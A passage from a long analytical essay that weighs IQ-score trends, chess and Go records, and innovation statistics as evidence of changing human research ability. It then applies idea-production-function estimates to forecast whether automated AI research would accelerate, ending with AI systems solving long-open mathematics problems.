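Comparing generations also requires that people of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whenever they take the test. If two conscripts reason equally well but the one tested in 1982 grew up with puzzles and multiple-choice exams, he will probably score higher. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) tested this condition in several datasets from different generations and found that it generally failed, so the gains could not simply be a rise in the underlying abilities. Greater willingness to guess also contributed to the gains, although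 Pietschnig and Voracek cite studies in which substantial gains remained after researchers adjusted for test-taking habits.

The top of the distribution matters most for Flynn's calculation, and the evidence about it conflicts. Thomas Teasdale and David Owen found that gains among Danish conscripts were concentrated among low scorers, while the share with very high scores hardly changed. A test with too few hard questions would give the same result, because people who already answer nearly everything correctly cannot improve much. Jonathan Wai and Martha Putallaz studied American children in the top 5% who took college-entrance and similar tests at a younger age than usual. Between 1981 and 2010, these children's mathematics scores rose about as fast as scores in the general population. But the children had chosen to enter talent searches, and mathematics tests depend heavily on teaching.

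The gains have slowed, and in some countries they have reversed. Pietschnig and Voracek estimate that fluid scores rose by 4.3 points per decade from the early 1950s to 1985 but by only 2.2 from then until 2013. Crystallised scores almost stopped rising after 1987. They also cite reports of falling scores in Denmark and Finland. In Norway, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that conscripts' scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and fell among those born later. Both trends appeared among brothers, so changes in which families had children cannot explain them. In American online tests from 2006 to 2018, verbal and matrix reasoning scores fell but mental rotation scores rose.

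The decline in intelligence test scores that began with people born in the 1970s came much too late to cause the long fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues' measure of research productivity for the American economy fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while average test scores rose by roughly 20 points.

### Howard's search for real-world signs

Robert Howard, a psychologist in Australia, thought Flynn had given up on real-world evidence too soon. In a 1999 article he pointed out that the United States granted 48,871 patents in 1963 and 121,697 in 1996, but these totals include patents granted to foreigners. Gobet, Campitelli and Waters reply in *Rise of Human Intelligence* that Howard's own figures for American patents per head do not rise. Howard had compared the first year with the last. They fitted a line through all the years, and it sloped slightly downwards.

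Howard (2001), in *Searching the real world for signs of rising population intelligence*, found that the number of scientific articles rose enormously between 1955 and 1997. The number of authors also rose enormously, and articles per author fell by a fifth, from 0.967 to 0.771. Growing teams can lower this ratio even if nobody does less work. Howard argued that rising intelligence would be expected to increase the total number of articles, but so would hiring more scientists.

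Howard also took up Flynn's question about teachers by surveying people who had taught in Australian high schools for at least 20 years. As Flynn would have predicted, most thought that pupils' general intelligence had not risen since 1979, though most also thought that pupils' practical ability had. Howard suspected that falling motivation had hidden a real improvement. That is possible, but it means that no answer the teachers gave about intelligence could have counted against his view.

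At the low end of the distribution, the share of American schoolchildren whom schools classified as mentally retarded fell from 2.2% in 1976–77 to 1.3% two decades later, while the share classified as learning disabled rose. Howard acknowledges that schools may simply have switched to a kinder label.

### Younger chess champions

Howard considered chess the best place to look for rising intelligence because the rules stay the same, almost anyone can enter, and results are objective. The median age of the world's top ten players dropped from the late thirties in the 1970s to the mid-twenties in the 1990s. Teenagers won about 3% of new grandmaster titles in the 1950s and 15% in the 1990s. Bobby Fischer's record as the youngest grandmaster, set at 15 in the late 1950s, stood until 1991. By 1999 the record was 13 years and 10 months.

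Howard thought better training was an unlikely cause. The Soviet Union had treated chess as a national sport since the 1920s, finding talented children early and coaching them, so any effect of training should have appeared there long before 1970. He also found that the median ages of bridge world champions and Go title winners fell for a time, then rose again.

Gobet and colleagues offered explanations that do not involve intelligence. Soviet players had to train for another profession, while most modern grandmasters only play chess. Strong players now start younger. The ChessBase database lists 871 tournaments in the 1970s and 8,120 in the 1990s, so a teenager can gain experience much faster. The first widely used computer database of games appeared in 1987, shortly before the records began to fall. Thinking times also became shorter and games were no longer adjourned overnight, changes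 that favour younger players.

A larger number of players lowers the record age for becoming a grandmaster even if nobody improves. About 600 people had an international rating of at least 2200 in 1971, compared with about 18,000 in 2001. If one in 6,000 such players had the talent and early start needed to become a grandmaster before turning 14, the expected number of these prodigies would have been 0.1 in 1971 and 3 in 2001.

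Timing also counts against Howard's explanation. Average test scores rose fairly steadily, but Fischer's record stood for more than 30 years and then fell repeatedly within a decade. It was also unclear whether chess skill reflects intelligence in adults. Gobet and colleagues knew of no study in which stronger adult players outscored weaker ones on any psychometric test.

Howard has since found a trend that fits their explanation better than his own. In *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, Howard (2026) reports that the median number of rated games players need to earn the grandmaster title has risen steadily, even as the youngest grandmasters have become younger. If children had simply become quicker learners, they should need fewer games. They seem to reach the title early because they play more games per year, although stronger opponents could also have raised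 the number of games needed. Howard still thinks top players have really improved, and now attributes part of the improvement to computers.

### Old games graded by computer

Measures based on players' ages and titles depend on who else is playing. Chess engines allow a more direct comparison, because a modern program can grade moves from 1890 and 2010 by the same standard. It calculates a player's error by estimating the player's advantage, usually in pawns, after the move played and after the best move available, then taking the difference. Research has no similar measure, because nobody can give scientists in 1900 and 2000 the same unsolved problem.

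Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, turned such errors into ratings. They first estimated a player's skill from the moves he chose, taking account of the alternatives in each position. They then calculated how large an error someone with that skill would make, on average, in a fixed set of reference positions. The rating is

3571 − 15,413 × expected error per move

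with errors scaled so that they count for less when one side is already far ahead. An expected error of 0.057 gives a rating of about 2690, near the top of the modern game, and 0.088 gives about 2210, the level of a national master. The table shows some of their results.

| Players or event | Rating implied by the moves |
|---|---|
| Howard Staunton's major matches, mid-1800s | 1940 |
| St. Petersburg 1914, finals | 2575 |
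| New York 1927 | 2580 |
| The Hague 1948 | 2639 |
| Curaçao 1962 | 2536 |
| Linares 1994 | 2517 |
| Corus 2006 | 2735 |
| Shanghai 2010 | 2831 |

Regan and colleagues describe this as steady progress, compare it with sporting records, and attribute it to better health and to greater wealth, which allows more people to take up the game. The events in the table look less steady. The rating rose by more than 600 points before 1914, hardly changed for 80 years, and then rose again once players had strong computers. Most of the rise in test scores came during the flat period. Single events are noisy, though, and a 2007 tournament at Sofia has a rating of only 2576.

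A larger study, *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020), found more continuous improvement across more than 24,000 professional chess games from the past 125 years. The games were those of world champions and their opponents, according to *Better than our predecessors* (2020), a summary from Sunde's university, LMU. Players improved until their mid-thirties and then levelled off, and those born later chose the best move more often than earlier players had at the same age. Nautilus' *Scientists Analyzed 24,000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition* (2020) quotes the paper as finding a steady rise over the twentieth century that steepened in the 1990s.

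The improvement followed players' year of birth rather than the year of the game, so tools that helped everyone at once cannot be the only cause. Rising intelligence would fit this pattern, but so would better training in childhood. Strittmatter and colleagues point to greater experience, possibly as a result of digital training. The world champions and their challengers are also a tiny elite drawn from a growing number of players, so their play could improve even if talent in the population stayed the same.

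### How much preparation contributes

These studies leave out the first moves of each game because players memorise openings. That removes only part of the benefit of preparation. Modern professionals often prepare well beyond the tenth move, and someone who has studied an opening with a computer also understands the positions that follow. Regan and colleagues deliberately ignore where a good move came from. They mention the objection that Anatoly Karpov and Viktor Korchnoi, the leading players of the late 1970s, would have played 50 to 100 points better with modern databases. The five tournaments from 2010 that they list average about 2770, nearly 200 points above the 1914 finals. If the objection is right, preparation could explain a quarter to half of that difference.

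*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) analyses 11.6 million moves from games played between 1985 and 2021 by each year's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 players over 65. The top players' accuracy rose with the strength of the best available engine (a correlation of 0.75). Any two series that rise over the same decades will be correlated, so this is weak evidence on its own that engines improved play. The abrupt improvement among juniors in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet spread, is stronger evidence. Newer engines based on neural networks had not noticeably improved the top players' moves by 2021.

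Chess during the Cold War provides better evidence of cause and effect. Chess computers went on sale in the West in 1977 but remained practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until the late 1980s (INSEAD Knowledge, *How AI can improve human performance*). Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used this difference to show that the computers helped players improve by substituting for scarce human training partners. Players with access improved because they had more chances to practise, not because they had become more intelligent than the Soviets.

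### Go before and after AlphaGo

The contrast is even sharper in Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses a program stronger than any human to grade 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. It covers the first 60 moves of each game and compares each player with their own play over time. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years. Then, in 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and within a few years human play had improved substantially.

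Japan, long one of the strongest Go countries, had some of the world's largest gains in test scores during the period when the quality of professional play was flat. Whatever the tests measured there, its rise did not make professionals noticeably better at Go. The comparison is imperfect because professionals are a small elite selected through long apprenticeships, and a general rise in ability might affect them less.

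Go players improved too fast after 2016 for a change in cognitive capacity to be the cause. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found little change immediately after AlphaGo's victory and a clear improvement once players could use open-source programs to analyse positions. Bilalić and colleagues write that South Korean players doing military service, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

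Memorising the computer's moves explains only part of the improvement. Shin and colleagues found that players also improved when they chose moves other than the one the program rated best, which happened about 60% of the time. They improved between moves 21 and 50 as well, although 99% of games differ from every earlier game by move 21. Players seem to have learned some general principles from the program. A scientist who learns a better method may improve in the same way, and a count of discoveries would not distinguish this from an increase in ability.

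### Ability and output among people of the same generation

Test scores still help predict who will make discoveries. In the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, American researchers identified children who scored in the top 1% in mathematical reasoning at about age 13 and followed them for decades. By their early fifties, 1,650 of them had published 7,572 refereed articles and obtained 681 patents, far more than one would expect from a random group. Even within the top 1%, those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to publish scientific papers and obtain patents. This difference remained among people with the same level of degree.

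Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues (2017) matched Finnish conscripts' test scores to patent records. Men with higher scores were much more likely to become inventors, partly because they got more education. Scores mattered more for becoming an inventor than for becoming a doctor or lawyer. The relationship also held between brothers, so family background cannot explain all of it.

These results are a poor basis for predicting how many more inventors a 20-point gain from the Flynn effect should produce, because part of the advantage of a high score comes from beating other people to scarce opportunities. Suppose a country has 1,000 research posts and fills them with the 1,000 highest scorers, who go on to produce nearly all of its patents. If everyone's score rises by 20 points, the same 1,000 people get the posts. Their output increases only if the extra points reflect greater ability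 to do research, and comparisons within one generation cannot show whether they do.

This also limits what Flynn can infer from the missing surge. If Dutch companies employed the same number of researchers in 1982 as in 1965, a ninefold increase in people scoring above 150 should have made the available inventors more able, but not nine times as numerous. Their output would have depended on how much harder their problems had become.

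### Claims that intelligence has fallen

Some writers draw the opposite conclusion from innovation records. In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner counted more than 7,000 important events in a published history of science and technology and divided them by world population. The rate peaked around 1873 and then declined. He also calculated that American patents per head peaked in 1915. In his 2003 book *Human Accomplishment*, Charles Murray used the amount of space reference works give to scientists and artists up to 1950, and also found a decline per head that began in the nineteenth century.

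Neither Huebner nor Murray blamed falling intelligence. Huebner thought that technology might be approaching physical or economic limits, while Murray put more weight on culture, including a weaker sense of purpose. In 2012 the psychologist Michael Woodley connected Huebner's innovation rate to heredity. People with higher test scores had fewer children in many industrial countries, so he argued that the genetic component of intelligence had declined while better schooling and nutrition pushed scores up. His estimates of that component closely followed the innovation rate. In 2013 he and two colleagues added that reaction times had slowed since the Victorian era, which they took to imply a loss of about 14 IQ points.

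The argument requires only a modest decline in the average. If the inherited component of IQ fell by one point per generation for four generations, lowering the average from 100 to 96, the share of people above 150 would drop by 63%, from 0.043% to 0.016%. If a few exceptional people make most important discoveries, this change could matter even though nobody would notice it in daily life. Because the supposed decline is genetic, rising test scores do not directly refute it.

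But the innovation series is weak evidence for it. History books have limited space, and historians know which discoveries of the 1870s turned out to matter but can only guess about those of the 1990s. Many modern advances are also improvements inside larger systems, and a chronology may not list them separately. If historians include roughly the same number of events for every year, the rate per head must fall as the population grows. World population grew from about 1.4 billion in 1873 to 6.5 billion in 2005, so at a constant number of events per year the rate would fall by nearly 80%.

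Dividing by world population makes the measure more misleading, because most population growth took place in countries where few people had the schooling or equipment to do research. Dividing by the number of researchers would give an even steeper decline, but that decline could not be attributed to ability alone.

Woodley's correlation has the same weakness as the one between chess accuracy and engine strength. His genetic series is estimated largely from birth patterns rather than measured, and it changes slowly in one direction for generations at a time. Urbanisation, the size of the scientific literature and the average age of the population also change this way, and any of them would correlate with a long decline in listed events. To support a causal claim, he would need to show that innovation per researcher fell less in countries where the estimated genetic decline began later or was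 slower, after allowing for wealth and education.

The reaction-time evidence has problems too. Victorian and modern researchers used different timing equipment and tested different kinds of people. Their results differ by a few hundredths of a second, and delays in a modern computer or display can be that large.

Gilfillan claimed in 1935 that native ability was declining, at a time when American test scores were rising and before the transistor, the discovery of DNA's structure and the digital computer industry. Flynn's puzzle and Woodley's explanation both start from the absence of a surge in invention, and both treat the number of discoveries as a measure of mental ability. Chess and Go records come closer to measuring ability because the problems stay the same. They show no sign of decline among the best players, but their gains follow training and tools more closely than they follow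 test scores.

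## Using historical research productivity to forecast automated AI research

If AI systems did AI research, a discovery that halved the computing power they need would let a company run twice as many of them on the same chips. Discoveries by human researchers do not directly increase the number of researchers. Forecasters use the idea production function, which economists developed for human research, to predict whether the feedback from automated research would make progress speed up or fade.

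### The threshold at r = 1

In the equation g = α S^λ A^(−β), research input S and technology A are separate quantities. Chan and colleagues consider what happens when AI does all the research on AI software and the stock of chips stays the same. A then measures the quality of the software, and doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run. Research input is therefore proportional to A, so S = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

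g = α k^λ A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement in the software raises its growth rate. If λ is smaller, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β, so the threshold between the two cases is r = 1.

If cumulative research input doubles when r = 2, the software becomes four times as good, so the AI workforce grows by more than the next, harder problems require. When r = 0.5, the software and the workforce each improve by only 41%, so the next doubling of input takes longer.

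Forecasters can estimate r without knowing λ or β separately. If technology grows at a steady rate, research input must be growing just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input.

Papers define r differently, however. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses it for 1 + λ − β, which also has a threshold of 1 but otherwise takes different values.

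### The estimate for the whole economy

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for the economy as a whole, which gives an r of 0.31. The β is adapted from Bloom and colleagues' main estimate of 3.1, which used a λ of 1. Lowering λ to 0.75 attributes part of the fall in research productivity to crowding and less of it to idea difficulty, so β drops to 2.4. This barely changes r, which was 0.32 (1/3.1) before the revision, because both pairs of values must match the same historical growth rates and r depends only on those rates.

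The threshold of 1 does not apply to the r of 0.31, because doubling total factor productivity does not double the number of AI researchers. An r below 1 therefore does not imply here that automated research would fade. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the figures to ask how fast technology would advance if AI research effort grew for other reasons, such as more chips and better algorithms.

In their baseline, total factor productivity grows 1.25% a year when the number of researchers grows 4% a year (0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4). For technology to advance ten times as fast, the number of researchers would eventually have to grow 40% a year. Because growth responds to extra researchers with a delay, they add an initial 21.5-fold jump in the number of researchers (10 to the power of 1/0.75). A century of progress in a decade would then take about 620 times as many researchers (21.5 × 1.4^10). In their conservative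 scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade, which raises total factor productivity about 50-fold. At 1.25% a year, the same rise would take more than 300 years.

Progress can therefore be very fast even if r is low, as long as something else keeps expanding the research workforce. But the calculation treats thinking as the only input. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the need for laboratory equipment and slow experiments such as drug trials would hold progress back, though they still expect a century of progress in less than a decade.

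Correcting β for a fall in researchers' average ability also raises r. The table applies the correction to MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, keeping λ at 0.75. Its last row uses Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of a 1.2% yearly fall in average ability.

| Yearly change in average ability | Growth in research input | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 2.4 | 0.31 |
| −0.6% | 3.4% | 2.0 | 0.37 |
| −1.2% | 2.8% | 1.7 | 0.45 |

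The corrected figures suit AI better because a company can run more copies of a system without lowering their average ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for falling ability differently, by suggesting that λ would be closer to 1 for AI researchers. If half of the crowding penalty disappeared, λ would be 0.875 and r would be 0.36. Using this higher λ with the corrected figures would count the same decline in ability twice.

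### Estimates for AI software

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three areas of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean that progress accelerates under full automation.

These values are not directly comparable with 0.31, because r depends on how one measures technology. If technology grows twice as fast under a new measure, r doubles too, although the research is the same. With a λ of 1 and the β of 0.2 calculated earlier, r for computer chips was about 5. That value does not mean that chip research came close to an explosion, because a chip with twice as many transistors does not supply twice as many engineers.

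AI software is a better match, though still an imperfect one. If A measures how efficiently an AI system runs, doubling A doubles the number of copies that can run. Ho and Whitfill's estimates instead use training efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a system to a given standard. More efficient training mostly produces better systems rather than more of them, so using these estimates means assuming, as Chan and colleagues do, that gains in capability act like extra researchers.

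Ho and Whitfill measured research input by counting each field's papers in OpenAlex, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of distinct authors. For output, Ho and Whitfill used existing estimates of software progress, which give one average growth rate per field instead of a value for each year. Because many combinations of λ and β fit a single average, they began with a broad range of plausible values and used Bayesian inference to update it with the data. Exponential growth was the typical result under the initial range.

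| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |

Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Chess programs have the best data on output, because their ratings record progress year by year, though work on them may be a poor guide to work on language models. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of 0.83 for chess programs, and Tadepalli calculates a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12 from their standard error.

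The intervals also leave out some errors in the data. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique inspired by work in computer vision, but a count of language papers omits that work. Ho and Whitfill think that including more outside research would probably raise r, because academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so the same output would have come from slower growth in input.

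Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list estimates of software progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others cover every kind of software improvement. They assume that research input triples each year. If software efficiency also triples, r is 1. If it grows tenfold, r is 2.1 (ln 10 ÷ ln 3), and if it grows 1.5-fold, r is 0.37.

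Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how quickly progress could accelerate. Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. At these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

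This timing is much less certain than the direction, because it depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. Halving both leaves r at about 1.4 but lengthens the time from 17 months to about 32. A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic but hope the data are still good enough to estimate the ratio.

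Every improvement also takes time to build and put to use. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software quality ends up doubling about every two weeks, while a large training run can take three months or more. Companies might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model. Ord shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero. Even if that time has a minimum, progress could still outpace any exponential for a while.

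### Computing power as a bottleneck

In the past, research equipment grew along with the number of researchers, and series based on spending, such as Bloom and colleagues', measure the combined effect of both. A forecast in which AI labour multiplies while the stock of chips stays fixed requires the effect of labour alone, which must be smaller.

Research productivity is especially hard to isolate in AI because computing power has grown enormously and some software improvements help only at large scale. Tadepalli reports that Hans Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and only the remaining factor of 2.6 would have been available at any scale. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, adds that the improvements that help most at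 scale also need the most computing power to find and test. If the number of chips had stayed fixed, researchers would probably have found fewer of these improvements and benefited less from them.

Ho and Whitfill tried to separate the contributions of labour and computing power using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a continuously compounded rate of 0.85 a year (2.3-fold), spending on computing power at 1.3 (3.7-fold) and software efficiency at 1.1 (threefold). OpenAI's 2024 budget included $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries. After adjustments, they set computing power's share of research input at two-thirds. Total input therefore grew at about 1.15 a year, and dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that figure gives an r of roughly 0.96.

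That figure still holds only if staff and computing power grow together. In the simplest model that gives computing power a two-thirds share, doubling labour alone raises research input by only 26% (2 to the power of one third is 1.26). Returns to labour alone are then a third as large. The estimate from OpenAI falls to about 0.3 and those from paper counts fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, so none implies acceleration.

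The reduction could be smaller or larger depending on how well labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates this from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When computing power became cheaper relative to researchers, the companies used more of it per employee, and the size of this response gives the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips, but if it is below 1, the chips eventually limit progress however many researchers a company has.

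Whitfill and Wu's first model treats computing power as a general resource and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so the original condition, r above 1, still applies. Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, which become more expensive as those models grow. Its estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. With an elasticity near zero, extra labour achieves almost nothing without more experiments. Automation could then cause an explosion only if each discovery made the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

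The data don't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, in line with one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same year, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The wrong ratio would not matter if it were constant, but if the ratio changed over time, the second model could be badly wrong, because it in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

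Software progress may accelerate greatly even if computing power is a bottleneck. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates that with an elasticity of about 0.83, unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. This limit is very sensitive to the elasticity. If labour and computing power have equal weight, the same formula gives a maximum speedup of 32-fold at 0.83, but only threefold at 0.61 and twofold at 0.5.

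Researchers might also learn to do more with small experiments. If a trial at a thousandth of full scale predicted the full-scale result, a company could run a thousand trials with the compute needed for one full-scale trial. Whitfill and Wu note that this removes the bottleneck only if such predictions keep improving. Better training algorithms do not help by themselves. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also let companies build larger models, and the next round of experiments has to match that larger scale.

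### More researchers and abler researchers

American research effort grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s. Even the largest estimated changes in researchers' ability are much smaller, and these estimates differ on whether ability rose or fell. Forecasters can therefore learn something from the historical record about adding more researchers like those of the past, but very little about adding much more capable ones.

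Suppose output is proportional to researchers' ability under one theory and to the tenth power of ability under another. If ability rose by 3% over several decades, output would rise by 3% under the first theory and 34% under the second. Errors in measuring a 23-fold increase in research effort could hide either gain. If AI then doubled researchers' ability, output would double under the first theory and be multiplied by 1,024 under the second.

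Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that human history is a poor guide to AI progress because people have never been able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or redesign how their brains work. They have only reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in more people and better tools. An AI could do the equivalent of improving its own brain, so he expected its progress to rise much more steeply than human progress has.

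He compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first man-made reactor, k was only 1.0006, yet the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. For AI, the corresponding question is whether an improvement in intelligence leads to a further improvement at least as large.

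His positive evidence comes from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence apparently did not become exponentially harder. He admits this summary is heavily oversimplified. The time natural selection needed to improve brains is weak, indirect evidence of how much work engineers need to improve software. Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger over time, in which case similar intervals would not mean similar effort.

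Yudkowsky sets out two opposing views. In the first, the "intelligence fizzle", most problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. If 1,000 units of work produce an improvement of 3 (the base-10 logarithm of 1,000), putting that improvement back into research as 3 more units of work raises the total only to about 3.001. Falling research productivity gives this view some support. But that decline shows what happens when people of roughly constant ability face harder problems, and Yudkowsky argues that the ability of AIs doing research would not stay constant.

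The other view, which he attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, starts from the fact that the world economy has long grown roughly exponentially, even though it is full of intelligent people who reinvest their gains. On this view, AI would raise the growth rate gradually, and no single system could matter much compared with billions of people. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in a series of blog posts in 2008. The argument about a single system is weaker if one company can run the equivalent of millions of expert researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate. The growth record cannot show which view is right, because human brains did not change much in any period it covers.

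Most current models do not test Yudkowsky's claim. Ord points out that they describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers grows, rather than an explosion of intelligence. He regards their results as something of a lower bound, because developers could also make the systems more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill are less sure that the results are too low. More intelligent researchers might be worth far more than extra copies, which would raise r. But intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than the efficiency measures in existing estimates, which would lower r.

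Figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a rough exchange rate between quality and quantity. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. Earlier research implies that one extra point is worth about 16 to 35% more copies. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so it would multiply the effective workforce by 2 to 3.9. Chan and colleagues assume that it only doubles the workforce, which is the bottom of this range. At the top, an r of just over 0.5 would be enough for acceleration. But these figures combine studies of different tasks and older models, and extra copies may make up for lower ability more easily on test questions than in open-ended research.

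In the same framework, software progress would sustain its own acceleration before full automation if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents appeared, the estimated increase has been about 9% per point.

### Two conditions for acceleration

Tadepalli models AI research as a set of tasks that are all necessary. AI becomes more efficient when the same computing power gets more done on tasks it can already perform, and more capable when it can perform tasks that previously needed a person. Greater efficiency alone eventually stops helping, because people hold up the remaining tasks. Greater capability alone also fails, because the same chips have to cover more tasks and the total amount of AI labour has not grown. Progress keeps accelerating only if two ratios both exceed 1:

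efficiency returns = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research input

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth in research input)

Here σ, between 0 and 1, describes how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Efficiency grows at a continuously compounded rate of about 0.92 a year and research input at 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

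Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the human-only share from tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes in half of its attempts. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to better software. From how long METR's tasks take people, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. With a σ of 0.61, capability returns come to 3.45.

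He then varied the inputs in 200,000 simulations. Capability returns exceeded 1 in 85% of them, efficiency returns in 56%, and both in 49%. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only span the published evidence. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

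Capability in this model means the range of human tasks that AI can do, not ability beyond the best humans. An AI that chose research directions better than any scientist would count only as more efficient at that task. Enough mediocre work can therefore replace brilliant work within a task, though not across the whole of research. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which might be a bottleneck even in simulations that meet both conditions.

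AI research could supply evidence that human history lacks, because developers can change a system's ability while holding its budget, chips and working time fixed. They could give several generations of models the same unsolved research problems and compare how much each improved a training method. Repeating the test with more copies of the older models would show how far extra copies can make up for lower ability. To measure the computing bottleneck, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and checking whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The largest tests would cost as much as training a leading model, so few organisations could run them.

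## What AI research labour has produced so far

Open problems in mathematics offer a rough test of whether research labour has become more productive, because a conjecture from 1957 is still the same problem today. If AI solves it after decades of human failure, the difference must come from the labour. AI solved many such problems in the autumn of 2026. AI companies' progress on their own systems also seems to have sped up, but less dramatically.

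### Problems that had been open for decades

Linear programming finds the best way to meet a set of constraints, such as the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient. The allowed solutions form a shape with flat faces, often in thousands of dimensions. The standard procedure, the simplex method, moves along the edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that no two corners of a shape with n faces in d dimensions are more than n − d edges apart. For example, a cube has six faces in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart.

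Francisco Santos found a counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5%, according to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Researchers turned to a weaker claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allows the distance to grow as fast as some fixed polynomial in n and d. The mathematician Gil Kalai ran an open online collaboration on it in 2010, without success. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released a disproof on 24 November 2026. OpenAI also proved the sunflower conjecture, the subject of a second collaboration that Kalai ran in 2015 and 2016.

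In the same release, OpenAI answered a question open since Leonid Khachiyan's 1979 work on linear programming. Khachiyan's method is efficient, but it needs more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits. OpenAI's model found a strongly polynomial algorithm, which is an efficient one whose number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, writes that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the disproof took, what instructions the model received or how much people guided it.

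The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem in group theory that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code.

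Here the AI agents checked a known proof, starting from a plan of the argument that the staff gave them. The work still required some mathematics, because the agents and staff had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The 24 days are therefore evidence of speed on a huge but well-specified task, and are not comparable to the decades that people spent discovering the proof.

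### Counting the failures

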